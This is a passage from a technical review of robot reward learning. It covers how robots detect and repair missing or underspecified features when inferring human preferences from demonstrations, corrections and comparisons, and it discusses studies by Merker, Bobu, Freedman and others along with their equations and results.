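The term r̄ is a reward shared by all trajectories. Each centre μₖ marks a region of the state space, σ sets the region's width, and zₙ,ₖ,ₐ is the bonus or penalty for action a in that region during trajectory n. The measure of missing information is the sum of the absolute values of these bonuses and penalties, averaged over trajectories.

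Training has two phases. The first fits r̄ with every zₙ at zero, so the recorded data explain as much as they can. The second freezes r̄ and learns the zₙ while penalising their size. It also penalises changes to the policy that applies when zₙ is zero, so any improvement has to come from the zₙ.

In the blood-pressure example, the shared reward favours B by ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10 under a Boltzmann model with β = 1. Making every decision 95% predictable requires a shift of 4.04 for patients who received A and 1.85 for the others, an average of 2.4 across all patients. If doctors had chosen A for only 5% of patients, the average would be 0.3. The measure grows with the variation that the records leave unexplained, but it would also be 0.3 if those 5% of choices were mistakes.

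Benac and colleagues tested the method by hiding information from the learner. In three navigation tasks, the learner saw only an agent's position, while hidden variables determined whether the agent should turn left or right. They also withheld different sets of variables in a cancer simulator with 30 monthly chemotherapy decisions and in hospital records of 1,684 intensive-care stays by patients with low blood pressure.

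| Task | What the learner saw | Actions matched with zₙ = 0 | Actions matched with learned zₙ | Average size of zₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one turn | position | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two turns set by one hidden variable | position | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two turns set by two hidden variables | position | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer simulator | all variables but one | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
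| Cancer simulator | time and two tissue measures | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer simulator | time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | all recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | time and weakly predictive variables | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

For navigation, the percentages cover only the areas where the hidden variables matter. Two turns controlled by one hidden variable needed no more extra information than a single turn, but two independent variables needed more than twice as much. In the intensive-care data, adding variables only weakly related to treatment hardly changed the measure, so it does not simply reflect the number of variables. The centres also show where information is lacking. In the cancer simulator, when the learner was given only the time, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning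 failed around months 3, 9 and 22, and the method made its largest adjustments near those months.

The percentages for learned zₙ are weaker evidence than they look, because the method fits each zₙ to the same trajectory it is meant to explain. In the intensive-care task, each stay has 120 adjustable numbers (30 centres times four actions) but averages only about 59 recorded steps. The size penalty keeps most of these numbers small, but we should still expect a good match. The differences in size between conditions are more informative than the percentages.

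The measure for intensive care is still 5.63 when all recorded variables are visible. Clinicians may have used bedside observations that weren't recorded in the database, or they may have disagreed with one another or made mistakes. The method can't distinguish these possibilities because it assumes near-optimal decisions. A low β could have the same explanations. Comparisons collected from many people are similarly ambiguous, and *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) applies the Borda-count result of Siththaranjan and colleagues to them, treating the differences between people as the hidden context.

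### Options that the person did not have

The Boltzmann model compares what a person did with everything else they could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) examines what happens when the robot gets this set of alternatives wrong. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes they also considered the cheaper, larger packet next to it concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

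The same error can look like a missing feature. In the three-path example, choosing the middle path led to a low β because neither weight makes that path best. But perhaps the person wanted to keep the arm as far from the laptop as possible, couldn't guide it along the outermost path, and chose the best path they could manage. In that case, the robot has the right feature, and its β is low because it compared the choice with a path the person couldn't follow.

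Freedman and colleagues simulated different kinds of mismatch between the options a person has and the options a robot assumes they have, using four grid worlds with lava to avoid and a goal to reach. They measured regret relative to a robot that knew the person's true options. Average regret was close to zero when the best option was in both sets. It was 0.23 when the robot's set contained all of the person's options plus a better one. Regret was highest when the two sets only partly overlapped and the best option was in the robot's set alone, averaging 2.06 and reaching 24.7 in one case. The person's choice can then be the worst option the robot considers, in which case the robot learns the opposite of what the person wants.

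Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming that the person had a large set of options, since errors in that direction were usually mild in their simulations. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend assuming a small set. For example, a person with limited control of a robot arm may be unable to avoid spilling some coffee. If the robot assumes that the person could have held the cup level, it may conclude that they wanted a spill. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, for a perfectly consistent person, overestimating the options can make the robot completely confident in the wrong reward, while underestimating them means, at worst, that it learns nothing.

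The two recommendations fit different situations. A large set is fairly safe if people can usually do what they want, but dangerous if they often can't carry out the best option, as is the case for many users of assistive arms. Jonnavittula and Losey's robot compares each demonstration only with similar or simpler ones, such as the same motion with small errors or fewer joystick commands. Ten students taught a seven-joint arm three tasks using a two-axis joystick that made the ideal motion impossible or very difficult. The robot estimated the reward more accurately, and had lower regret, than with a method that assumed any path was possible.

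A small set of alternatives can make missing features harder to detect. If they are all clumsier versions of what the person did, the demonstration scores higher than most of them under some weighting of the features, so the estimate of β is high. The robot then extrapolates confidently from features that may be the wrong ones.

Comparisons largely avoid the problem because the robot supplies both options, so they can help explain a low β after a demonstration. The robot shows the person the path they demonstrated next to the one its reward model predicts they would prefer. If they pick the robot's path, they probably could not demonstrate it. If they still prefer their own, the robot is probably missing a feature.

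A robot can also misjudge why a person acts as they do. Someone who knows that the robot is learning may exaggerate a detour to teach it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes work that found that assuming a person is deliberately teaching when they are just doing the task always leads to worse results than the opposite mistake.

### Separating the causes

Several of these causes can occur together, and none of the studies measures how often a robot would mistake one for another. The inputs in the last column follow from how each error arises.

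| Cause | Visible sign | Further input that separates it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing feature | β low under every weighting, even after pooling | Demonstrations in varied layouts, then a question about what matters |
| Missing feature with a correlated stand-in | β high, but the person objects when the layout changes | A demonstration after moving the object that seemed to matter |
| Noisy person | β low on most tasks | A calibration task with a known reward |
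| Feature that is hard to demonstrate | No clear peak for one demonstration, but a correct one after pooling | More demonstrations, or comparisons of paths that differ in that feature |
| Feature tied to an old layout | β̂ falls after an object moves | Pushes near the moved object, checked against its old position |
| Missing observation | Different actions in the same recorded state | New sensors or records, or asking what the person was looking at |
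| Wrong set of options | The person's choice looks poor beside paths the robot thinks were possible | A comparison between the person's path and the supposedly better one |

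## Finding known features that the demonstrations did not cover

A robot can have the right feature on its list and still fail to learn how much weight to give it. The person may have focused on keeping the cup upright and ignored its distance from the laptop, or the laptop may have been so far away that no path came near it. Either way, the demonstrations leave the feature's weight underspecified. This should be easier to repair than a missing feature because the robot can ask about a feature it already has, but it first has to work out which one to ask about.

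### Why indifference and inattention look alike

The Boltzmann model uses one β for everything a person does. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own:

P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢθᵢΦᵢ(τ)).

The weight θᵢ measures how much the person cares about feature i, and βᵢ measures how consistently their demonstrations reflect it. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the probabilities. Fixing the length of θ at one is enough to separate a single β from the weights, but not a vector of βs.

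Suppose the robot knows two features, the cup's distance from the laptop and its distance from the person. One person has weights of 0.6 and 0.8 but thinks only about the laptop while demonstrating, so β is 5 for the laptop and 0 for their own body. Another person has weights of 1 and 0 and a β of 3 for both features. Multiplying each weight by its β gives 3 and 0 for both people, so they give every trajectory the same probability. But if the robot later has to choose between moving the cup one unit farther from the laptop and one unit farther from the person, the first person wants it farther from their body and the second wants it farther from the laptop. A learner with a single β assumes equal attention to all features, so it treats both people as indifferent to the cup's distance from their body.

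Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove the much more general result that every reward fits the observed behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner, meaning a process that turns a reward into behaviour. For example, the planner could ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour. Preferring simple explanations does not help much, because reversing both the reward and the planner gives an explanation that is about as complex. A learner therefore needs some assumption about people that it cannot get from their behaviour. Merker and colleagues assume that a person asked to focus on a feature will do so.

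### When a different scene is enough

If the person is attentive and the scene is the problem, changing the scene can help. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that chooses the environments in which it watches an optimal agent. If it can set any rules for how actions change the state, it needs only a small number of environments to determine the reward up to scale and an added constant. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that when behaviour has a specified form of randomness, sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the idea of choosing environments to demonstrations, and *CRED* (2026) applies it to comparisons.

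These results depend on knowing how the person's behaviour follows from their reward. Someone who overlooks the laptop in one kitchen may overlook it in the next, in which case demonstrations in more kitchens add no information about the laptop's weight in the reward.

In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated a driver who tends not to notice ice, on which the car may slip sideways. When they used inverse reinforcement learning to explain the driver's route, it mistook this inattention for a preference and added a bonus for driving on ice. Even the best-fitting model drove more erratically than the original driver, sometimes failed to reach the goal, and largely avoided one of two ice patches that the original had used about equally. When they modelled attention directly instead, they recovered many of the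 simulated drivers' biases. But they gave the learner the true reward, and left inferring reward and attention together to future work.

A robot can also be cautious instead of asking. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) simulated a robot that had a feature for lava but had been tested by its designer only on dirt and grass, so the correct weight on lava was uncertain. The robot samples plausible weights and judges each state by the lowest reward that any of them gives it, so it avoids the lava. The drawback is that it would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be the better solution.

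### Estimating which features the person ignored

*Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying*, the method of Merker and colleagues, chooses the subject of such questions by looking at how much each feature varies. Someone who is trying to keep the cup away from the laptop will do so in every demonstration, so the laptop totals will be similar. If they are not thinking about the laptop, the totals will be scattered. For n demonstrations, the robot calculates the variance

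σᵢ² = (1/(n − 1)) Σⱼ (Φᵢ(τⱼ) − Φ̄ᵢ)²,

where Φ̄ᵢ is the average total of feature i.

This number can't be interpreted by itself, because the cup's height and its distance from a laptop vary by different amounts even when a person attends to both. Merker and colleagues simulate people who attend to every possible subset of the features, with βᵢ = 80 for features in the subset and 0 for the rest. They generate 20 demonstrations for each subset and repeatedly draw ten of them to see what variances occur. This gives two reference distributions per feature, one for attention and one for inattention, which they approximate with chi-squared distributions. The confidence gate for physical corrections needed labelled pushes from real people to get its reference distributions. Simulation takes less work, but real people rarely follow one feature closely and ignore another entirely.

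The robot then compares all possible sets U of underspecified features:

P(U | σ²) ∝ P(U) · Πᵢ P(σᵢ² | oᵢ),

where oᵢ is 0 if feature i belongs to U and 1 otherwise. Suppose the variance of the laptop feature is six times as likely under inattention as under attention, and the variance of the cup's tilt is ten times as likely under attention. With equal prior probabilities, the results are:

| Underspecified features | Relative likelihood | Probability |
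|---|---|---|
| laptop | 6 × 10 = 60 | 78% |
| neither | 1 × 10 = 10 | 13% |
| both | 6 × 1 = 6 | 8% |
| tilt | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1% |

The robot asks about the laptop.

The product treats the variances as independent, although features are often correlated. If the person sits beside the laptop and steers the cup away from their body each time, the laptop totals will also be similar, so the robot will not ask about the laptop.

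The test can also miss a feature that never varied in the scene. If every path passes the laptop at the same distance, the variance is close to zero, which normally indicates attention to that feature. Merker and colleagues list constant features among the causes of underspecification, but their test is better suited to finding inattention. Simulating the reference distributions in the same scene would prevent the false inference of attention, but it wouldn't reveal that the feature was never varied, because the variance would be close to zero with or without attention.

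### Removing features that nobody cares about

The totals of an irrelevant feature also vary widely. A person carrying coffee usually doesn't care how far the cup is from an apple, so asking about it would waste their time. The number of possible feature sets also doubles with each added feature, from 16 for four features to 256 for eight.

Merker and colleagues therefore have a language model, GPT-5.2, judge each feature before the variance test. Given a description of the task, the model judges whether a typical person would expect a clearly bad outcome if the robot ignored the feature. It must label doubtful features irrelevant. This step uses common sense instead of data to resolve part of the ambiguity between indifference and inattention. It works for apples, but it could discard an unusual preference that matters a lot to one person, and the robot would then never ask about it. Basing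 relevance judgements on the person's own instruction, as in *Masked IRL*, may reduce this risk.

### Asking for demonstrations and refitting the weights

The robot states its uncertainty using a fixed template, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and then asks for a few more demonstrations that take this feature into account.

A person concentrating on the laptop may let the cup tilt, so the targeted demonstrations can be weak on the features that the initial ones covered well. Merker and colleagues therefore fit one θ to all the demonstrations but use a separate β vector for each set. For the initial demonstrations, β is low for the underspecified features and high for the others. For the targeted demonstrations, it is high for the features the robot named and low for the rest.

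Differentiating the log-probability of a demonstration with respect to θᵢ shows the effect:

βᵢ (Φᵢ(τ) − E_θ,β[Φᵢ]).

This is the maximum-entropy gradient multiplied by βᵢ, so a demonstration hardly affects the weight of a feature the person wasn't attending to. Suppose the average distance from the laptop was 2 in ten initial demonstrations and 5 in five targeted ones. An ordinary fit gives weights that produce an average of 3, the mean of all 15. If the low β is exactly zero, the fit with two vectors gives weights that produce an average of 5. In practice, Merker and colleagues choose the low and high values of β by testing them on simulated feedback.

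### Results with simulated people

Merker and colleagues tested the method on a simulated seven-joint arm carrying coffee. The four features were the cup's distance from the laptop, distance from the person, height above the table and how upright it was. A simulated person gave ten demonstrations ignoring one or two of the features, then up to five targeted demonstrations. Merker and colleagues scored each learned reward by averaging the true reward of the 20 test trajectories it ranked highest, normalised by the range of true rewards in the test set.

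The method did better than asking about randomly chosen features, whichever single feature the person had ignored, and came close to a version that knew the ignored feature in advance. It also did better than random questions for all six pairs of ignored features, though the size of the advantage depended on the pair. When the person had ignored the cup's height, the reward was already high before any questions, because paths that satisfied the other three features tended to be low enough. An underspecified feature can therefore cause little harm, and the variance test does not measure that harm.

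With four irrelevant features added (the distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker), the method did at least as well as random questions in every case. These simulations favour the method because the simulated people ignore features in exactly the way the reference distributions assume. But they are also harder than reality, because a simulated person giving a targeted demonstration ignores every other feature, whereas a real person would probably still keep the cup roughly upright.

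### What an explanation changed for real people

Twelve people then guided a real Franka arm by hand. The experimenters told them all four objectives so that they had a reason to care about every feature. Each participant gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks. The initial demonstrations had neglected distance from the person in one task and distance from the laptop in the other. Everyone repeated both tasks under three conditions: the robot named the neglected feature, showed the best path under its current reward estimate, or asked for demonstrations without guidance.

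| Guidance before the demonstrations | Average change in normalised reward | Tasks in which participants said they emphasised the neglected feature |
|---|---|---|
| Robot named the feature | +0.021 | 23 of 24 |
| Robot showed its current path | −0.016 | 15 of 24 |
| None | −0.018 | 20 of 24 |

The difference in reward between conditions was significant (F(2,22) = 14.94, p < 0.001). The last column, from Merker and colleagues' questionnaire, suggests that watching the robot was a poor way to find out what it had failed to learn. In nine of the 24 tasks, participants who had watched the robot emphasised only features other than those it had failed to learn.

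However, the robot also learned differently in the explanation condition. It used two β vectors only there, because only the explanation gave it grounds to assume what people were attending to. When Merker and colleagues refitted the same explained demonstrations without the two vectors, the change in reward was −0.017, about the same as in the other conditions. When they used two vectors in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (all p ≥ 0.183). The gain therefore came mainly from the two-vector weighting, and the study does not show that an explanation alone leads to more useful demonstrations. The explanation may help mainly by justifying the weighting. The gain is also small, about 2% of the range between the worst and best test trajectories.

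After an explanation, participants' averages on the features the robot had not named became more spread out, as expected if they were paying less attention to those features. But the spread also grew for the named feature. For distance from the person, the standard deviation of participants' averages rose from 0.022 without guidance to 0.099. Some people took the robot's uncertainty about a distance as a request to show a safe working distance, and others as a request to stay as far away as possible. Merker and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour. If a robot pooled demonstrations from several such people, its variance test might indicate that they had ignored the feature it had just asked about.

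The explanation in this study always named the right feature, so the study tests how people respond to a correct diagnosis and doesn't measure how often the robot makes one. Participants did not find the task significantly less demanding with an explanation, and only five of the 12 preferred having one. Another five preferred seeing the robot's path, partly because it gave them something concrete to correct.

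### Using the diagnosis to choose comparisons

Asking for another demonstration relies on someone who has already struggled to show the feature. *Asking Smarter Questions*, a follow-up by the same researchers, keeps the diagnosis but asks people to compare pairs of trajectories instead. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) had earlier added questions about features to such comparisons, and its method found the correct reward faster than comparisons alone. The new method uses the person's demonstrations to decide which features to ask about.

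Active preference learning normally starts from the belief about θ that the demonstrations produced. For an underspecified feature, this belief can be confidently wrong, and the robot uses up its first questions undoing the mistake. The follow-up approximates the belief with a Gaussian and changes it for each group of features:

| Features | Mean of the prior | Precision (how tightly the prior holds the weight) |
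|---|---|---|
| Well covered by the demonstrations | as learned | as learned |
| Underspecified | 0 | 0, so the Gaussian favours no value |
| Irrelevant | 0 | c × the median precision of the well-covered features |

The number c is the fraction of ten language-model answers that label the feature irrelevant. The length of θ is at most one, so the flat part of the prior covers a bounded region.

The robot then picks the pair of trajectories whose answer q should reduce its uncertainty most, as measured by the mutual information

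I(θ; q) = H(θ) − E_q[H(θ | q)],

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose the weight on distance from the person is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the two paths differ by 3 units in that feature alone. With β = 1, the person picks the path they prefer with a probability of 95%, and the answer provides about 0.72 bits of information. If the paths differ only in distance from the laptop, whose weight the robot already knows, the answer provides none. The usual selection rule therefore concentrates on the underspecified features without any further instruction.

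The robot can also tell the person which features to focus on. When it interprets the answer, it sets βᵢ = 0 for every other feature, as if the two trajectories did not differ in those features.

In simulation, the method again started from ten demonstrations, in the coffee scene and in a kitchen scene where the arm carries a sharp utensil past a stove and a person. Averaged over 20 combinations of scene and ignored features, the new prior led to a reward 13.0% higher than standard active preference learning after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions. Replacing the original belief with a Gaussian alone made results worse, so the improvement came from discarding the wrong conclusions drawn from the demonstrations. But when the robot wrongly classed a well-covered feature as underspecified, it discarded a good estimate and started from a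 lower reward.

Explanations had mixed effects in the simulations. With one underspecified feature, the reward rose quickly and then declined as the questions continued. The answers showed that distance from the person mattered, but not how to balance it against the laptop. Because the length of θ is limited, the growing weight on one feature shrank the weights on the others. The paper suggests widening the person's attention again as the robot learns, but does not test this.

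A study with 12 people tested each of the two priors with and without an explanation. Each person answered ten questions per task about simulated trajectories. Both the new prior (F(1,11) = 126.68) and the explanation (F(1,11) = 71.92) significantly improved the reward, and together they improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.002 for the interaction). Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and lowered the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. Participants did not rank the explained versions significantly higher, and some disliked having to judge a single feature when they wanted to weigh several.

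The starting demonstrations in this study came from a simulated person, and the robot again received the correct diagnosis. So neither study with people tests the full sequence, in which the robot makes a diagnosis from real demonstrations and then asks a question based on it.

Comparisons required much less physical effort than demonstrations (3.8 versus 31.7 points). The two groups consisted of different people, because this analysis uses participants from the earlier Franka study. The difference in overall workload was not significant (p = 0.205).

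### When the feature is not among the candidates

Both methods require the feature to be on the list already. They use a language model to remove candidates rather than add new ones, and the robot can name only features it has.

An absent feature can also cause a wrong diagnosis. Suppose the person steers the cup away from their face and the robot has no feature for that. The cup's distance from the laptop may then vary between demonstrations, so the robot asks about the laptop. The person may not care about the laptop, but the method gives their next demonstrations a high β for it and can end up with a definite weight on the wrong feature. Merker and colleagues propose that the robot first ask whether the feature matters, which would prevent this error but would not reveal that the person wants to keep the cup away from their face. Estimating a single β for the whole demonstration may help,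 because that β can be low under every weighting when a feature is absent.

A feature can be on the list and still measure the wrong thing. *Asking Smarter Questions* includes a demonstration in which a real robot arm carries a knife past a cat and a stove. The stove feature measures distance to the centre of the cooktop, so the measured distance can be large even when the gripper passes close to the stove's edge. Asking more questions about the feature's weight would not correct this definition.

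Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a robot without a lava feature. It received 50 raw measurements for each patch of ground, and lava produced different measurements from dirt or grass. Many weightings of these measurements fitted the designer's tests, including some that penalised lava, so the cautious planner still avoided it. The robot did worse when its features came from a classifier that recognised only dirt, grass and the target. The classifier could label lava as the target, leaving the planner unable to distinguish the two.

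## Teaching a missing feature with feature traces

When a robot can't explain a push, it may be able to learn the missing feature from the person who pushed it. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues developed a method for this in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020). When β̂ is low, the robot pauses and asks the person to teach it the feature. It adds the feature to its list and then learns from the original push. In 2022, Bobu and colleagues extended the method to robots that start with no features. Most of the results below come from that longer study.

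Deep inverse reinforcement learning needs many demonstrations because they have to teach the robot what matters and how much it matters at the same time. Bobu and colleagues separate the two steps. The person first teaches the missing feature by itself, and the robot then learns its weight from ordinary corrections or demonstrations.

### What a feature trace contains

A *feature trace* is a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ along which the feature never rises:

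φ(s₀) ≥ φ(s₁) ≥ … ≥ φ(sₙ).

Here φ(s) is the feature's value in a single state, and Φ(τ) is the sum of these values along a trajectory τ. By default, a trace starts where the feature has its highest possible value and ends where it has its lowest.

Suppose the person wants the cup kept at least 30 cm to the side of the laptop, at any height. The feature they have in mind is

φ_laptop(s) = max(0, 0.3 − d),

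where d is the horizontal distance from the gripper to the centre of the laptop in metres. To give a trace, the person places the gripper directly above the laptop and guides it sideways until they are comfortable with the distance. If the robot records a state every centimetre, the trace has 31 states, with true values of 0.30, 0.29, 0.28 and so on down to 0. The person doesn't provide any of these numbers. Bobu and colleagues considered asking for them, but people are unreliable at putting numbers on their preferences, and the robot would need a very large set of labels.

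A single trace to the left is consistent with a feature that measures distance from the laptop and with one that measures how far left the gripper is. The person therefore gives several traces that leave the laptop in different directions and start at different heights, because repeating the same trace would not resolve the ambiguity.

Feature traces also cover states that good demonstrations avoid. Someone demonstrating how to carry coffee safely never holds the cup over the laptop, but every trace for the laptop feature starts there.

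### Training the feature

The robot represents the new feature as a small neural network that takes the raw state, such as the positions of the arm's joints and the objects, and returns one number. It trains the network on pairs of states.

If state s comes before state s′ in the same trace, s should have the higher value. The robot models the probability of this ordering as

P(s ≻ s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))),

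which is the Boltzmann formula for a comparison, with feature values in place of rewards. The ordering loss adds up over all such pairs:

L_order = −Σ log P(s ≻ s′).

If the network gives the earlier state a value of 0.9 and the later one 0.4, the pair contributes 0.47 to the loss. If it wrongly swaps the two values, the pair contributes 0.97.

The ordering loss compares states only within a trace, so it would allow one trace to fall from 0.9 to 0.5 and another from 0.4 to 0.1. A second loss encourages all the starts to have the same value, and likewise all the ends:

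L_equal = −Σ [log P(s ≻ s′) + log P(s′ ≻ s)],

where each pair consists of the starts of two traces or the ends of two traces. Each term is smallest when the two values are equal, because the network then gives either ordering a probability of one half. The robot minimises L_order + λL_equal, where λ sets the relative importance of the second loss.

The second loss lets a person teach the shape of a region without describing it. For example, someone who wants the robot to stay farther away in front of them than at their side can end the traces in front at a greater distance. Since all ends should have the same value, the network learns that the longer distance in front is equivalent to the shorter one at the side.

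A trace of 31 states gives 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs. Ten traces give 4,650 such pairs, plus 45 pairs of starts and 45 pairs of ends, for a total of 4,740, although the person has guided the arm through only 310 states. This total overstates the information collected, because the 465 orderings in a trace all follow from the 30 orderings between neighbouring states.

The 90 equality pairs could have too little influence beside the 4,650 ordered pairs. Bobu and colleagues found that training could then settle on a network that gives quite different values to the starts of different traces, and likewise to their ends. So they add each equality pair five times and set λ to 10, which gives the two kinds of pair roughly similar total weight, since 90 × 5 × 10 is 4,500.

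The orderings do not determine how fast the feature falls. A distance and its square order every trace identically, but they lead to different trade-offs once the robot multiplies the feature by a weight. The network's form and training therefore determine the feature's shape between the two ends, and only a comparison with the intended feature can show whether it is right.

### When no path runs from highest to lowest

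Some features don't fit the default assumption. Suppose the person dislikes the arm being above either of two objects and, less strongly, dislikes it passing between them. A trace that starts between the objects starts at an intermediate value, so treating it as if it started above an object would teach the wrong feature.

The person can therefore give *relative values* for the start and end, v₀ and vₙ, as percentages of the feature's range. Before applying the equality loss, the robot adjusts the values:

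- each start becomes φ(s₀) + (1 − v₀) × range
- each end becomes φ(sₙ) − vₙ × range

If the range is 1 and the person says a trace starts at 60%, the robot adds 0.4 to the value of the start. If φ(s₀) is 0.6, the adjusted value matches that of a full start. With the defaults of 100% at the start and 0% at the end, the robot makes no adjustment.

This brings back some of the numerical judgement that traces were meant to avoid, but only at the two ends of each trace. The feature's value still must not rise along a trace, so a person has to split a more complicated path into pieces.

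### From an unexplained push to a new weight

The online version of the method runs while the robot is doing a task:

1. The person pushes the arm, and the robot records the push and estimates β̂.
2. If β̂ is at least as high as a threshold, which Bobu and colleagues set to 0.1, the robot updates its weights as usual.
3. If β̂ is lower, the robot pauses the task and asks for feature traces.
4. It trains the network, scales its output to a standard range, and adds the new feature to the list with a weight of 0.
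5. It returns to the original push and uses it to update the weights, this time with the new feature included.
6. It moves back to where it was before the lesson, plans a new path and continues.

The new feature's weight starts at zero, so adding the feature does not change the robot's behaviour. The robot learns what the feature is from the traces, and learns from the push whether the person likes or dislikes it. Suppose the new laptop feature totals 6 along the planned path and 4 along the corrected path. With a step size of α = 0.1, the weight moves from 0 to 0.1 × (4 − 6) = −0.2, so the robot starts to avoid the laptop. The update changes only the weight of the feature that the push affected most, which after a lesson is normally the new one.

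Scaling the output makes the weights easier to compare. Without it, a network with outputs between 0 and 50 would need a much smaller weight than one with outputs between 0 and 1, even if the person cared equally about both features.

The method assumes that a low β̂ comes from a missing feature, not from clumsiness or a feature tied to an old layout. Bobu and colleagues argue that someone who has just intervened probably knows what they were trying to correct, which is reasonable when a feature is in fact missing.

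### What an expert could teach

The first experiments tested the features by themselves. Someone familiar with the algorithm guided a real seven-joint arm by hand to teach six features:

| Feature | What it measures | How a trace runs |
|---|---|---|
| Table | height above the table | from high up down to the table |
| Coffee | how far the cup is from upright | from upside down to upright |
| Laptop | horizontal closeness to the laptop, within 0.3 m | from above the laptop outwards |
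| Laptop in a new place | the same, tested where the laptop had not been in training | outwards from several laptop positions |
| Person | closeness to the person, counted from three times as far away in front as at the side | from in front of the person to the edge of the zone |
| Between objects | closeness to two objects, and to a lesser extent to the line between them | several kinds, some with relative values |

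The teacher gave 20 traces for each feature, or 40 for the new laptop position and the two objects. Bobu and colleagues drew random subsets of these traces, trained ten networks for each subset size, and compared them with the true feature in 10,000 states spread across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. They divided the mean squared error by that of an untrained network, so a score of 1 means no better than random.

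The learned table and laptop features were already good with four traces. With ten, most learned features closely resembled the true ones, except the feature for two objects, where the network learned the general shape but missed the finer structure. Across the six features, more traces reduced the error (F(8,526) = 21.1, p < 0.0001) and made the result depend less on which traces the network received (p = 0.0072).

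Putting the laptop in a new position is a demanding test because the network has to learn distance from the laptop rather than a fixed area of the table. The teacher made this possible by moving the laptop between training traces. A feature that passes this test should not need the repair that Lourenço and colleagues designed for features tied to an old layout.

*Extended Reality System for Robotic Learning from Human Demonstration* (Ngui, McBeth and colleagues, 2024) is a later study by another group that repeated part of this work on a different arm, a UR5e. The researchers taught it the table, laptop and person features, once by guiding the real arm and once by moving a virtual arm in a headset. They collected 20 traces per feature and trained ten networks on random sets of ten traces. Errors were comparable for the two kinds of traces, but lower in the headset for the laptop feature,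 where a translucent column above the laptop showed where to start. The learned zone around the person was too wide in both cases, perhaps because the teacher wanted more space than the assumed true feature allowed. The researchers gave all the traces themselves, so the results support the learning method but are not evidence about inexperienced teachers.

### Twelve inexperienced teachers

Bobu and colleagues had 12 people who did not know the method teach features to a simulated robot arm. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the participants dragged the simulated arm with a mouse instead of guiding a real one. They watched an instruction video, practised on one feature and saw what the robot had learned. Each person then gave ten traces for each of three features (table, laptop and person), without feedback until the end.

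Bobu and colleagues compared the participants' features with features trained on expert traces from the same simulator and with untrained networks. The participants' features had far lower errors than the untrained networks (p < 0.0001) and did not differ significantly from the expert features (p = 0.096). With 12 participants, the lack of a significant difference does not show that they taught as well as the experts, and Bobu and colleagues say they expect some loss of quality. Untrained networks are also easy to outperform, and a feature can be much better than random and still too inaccurate to plan with.

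Most of the frustration came from the simulator. Several participants said they knew which traces they wanted to give but found it hard to make them with a mouse. Participants who taught all three features better than average were more certain that the robot had learned correctly, even before they saw the result (p = 0.001). A robot might therefore use a teacher's confidence as a rough check on what it has learned, though this finding comes from a subgroup of a small study.

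All the participants had a technical background, and 11 of the 12 were men. More importantly, the experimenters described each feature and showed a picture of it before the participants taught it. Someone who pushes a robot at home has to work out the feature for themselves, and the study did not test whether people can do this.

### Does the new feature improve the reward?

To test whether the learned features lead to good rewards, Bobu and colleagues compared the online method with deep inverse reinforcement learning in three tasks on the real arm. In each task, the robot had two known features and lacked a third, which was distance to the laptop, height above the table or distance to the person. The true reward had a weight of −10 on both the missing feature and one known feature. The other known feature, the cup's angle, had a weight of zero, to test whether the methods would learn to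 ignore it.

The rival method, deep inverse reinforcement learning, fitted a neural network to demonstrations and also received the two known features. Bobu and colleagues varied the starts and goals of the demonstrations and made some of them specifically about the missing feature. A demonstration had 61 states on average and a trace had 31, so ten demonstrations contained about twice as many states as ten traces. The online method also received corrections, from which it learned the weights.

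The online method learned rewards closer to the true one than the deep network did at every amount of data (F(1,595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001). Its error fell with more traces, while the deep network's error showed no such trend. Bobu and colleagues also planned trajectories for 100 random start-goal pairs, and those based on the new feature scored better under the true reward (p = 0.0001). The deep network had learned roughly where the laptop or the person was, but not how to balance the missing feature against the known one.

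Ten demonstrations are few for a neural network, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that more might remove some of its disadvantage. The comparison supports their claim about efficiency, but it doesn't show that deep inverse reinforcement learning could never learn these rewards. The two methods also received different help, because only the traces came with the information that each followed one feature from high to low. The experiment measured the learned rewards, not how often a low β̂ would have triggered a lesson at the right moment.

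Bobu and colleagues then replaced the expert's traces with those of the 12 participants. They still used expert corrections to learn the weights, and expert demonstrations on the real arm for the rival method. The online method still learned better rewards (F(1,62) = 41.2, p < 0.0001). If only one feature is missing, even a rough version of it seems to help.

### Starting with no features

In the offline version, the person teaches every feature before the robot starts work. The robot begins with no features, learns them one at a time from traces, and then fits their weights to a few demonstrations using the maximum-entropy gradient. To estimate the expected feature totals in that gradient, it plans the best path under the current weights from the start to the goal of each demonstration.

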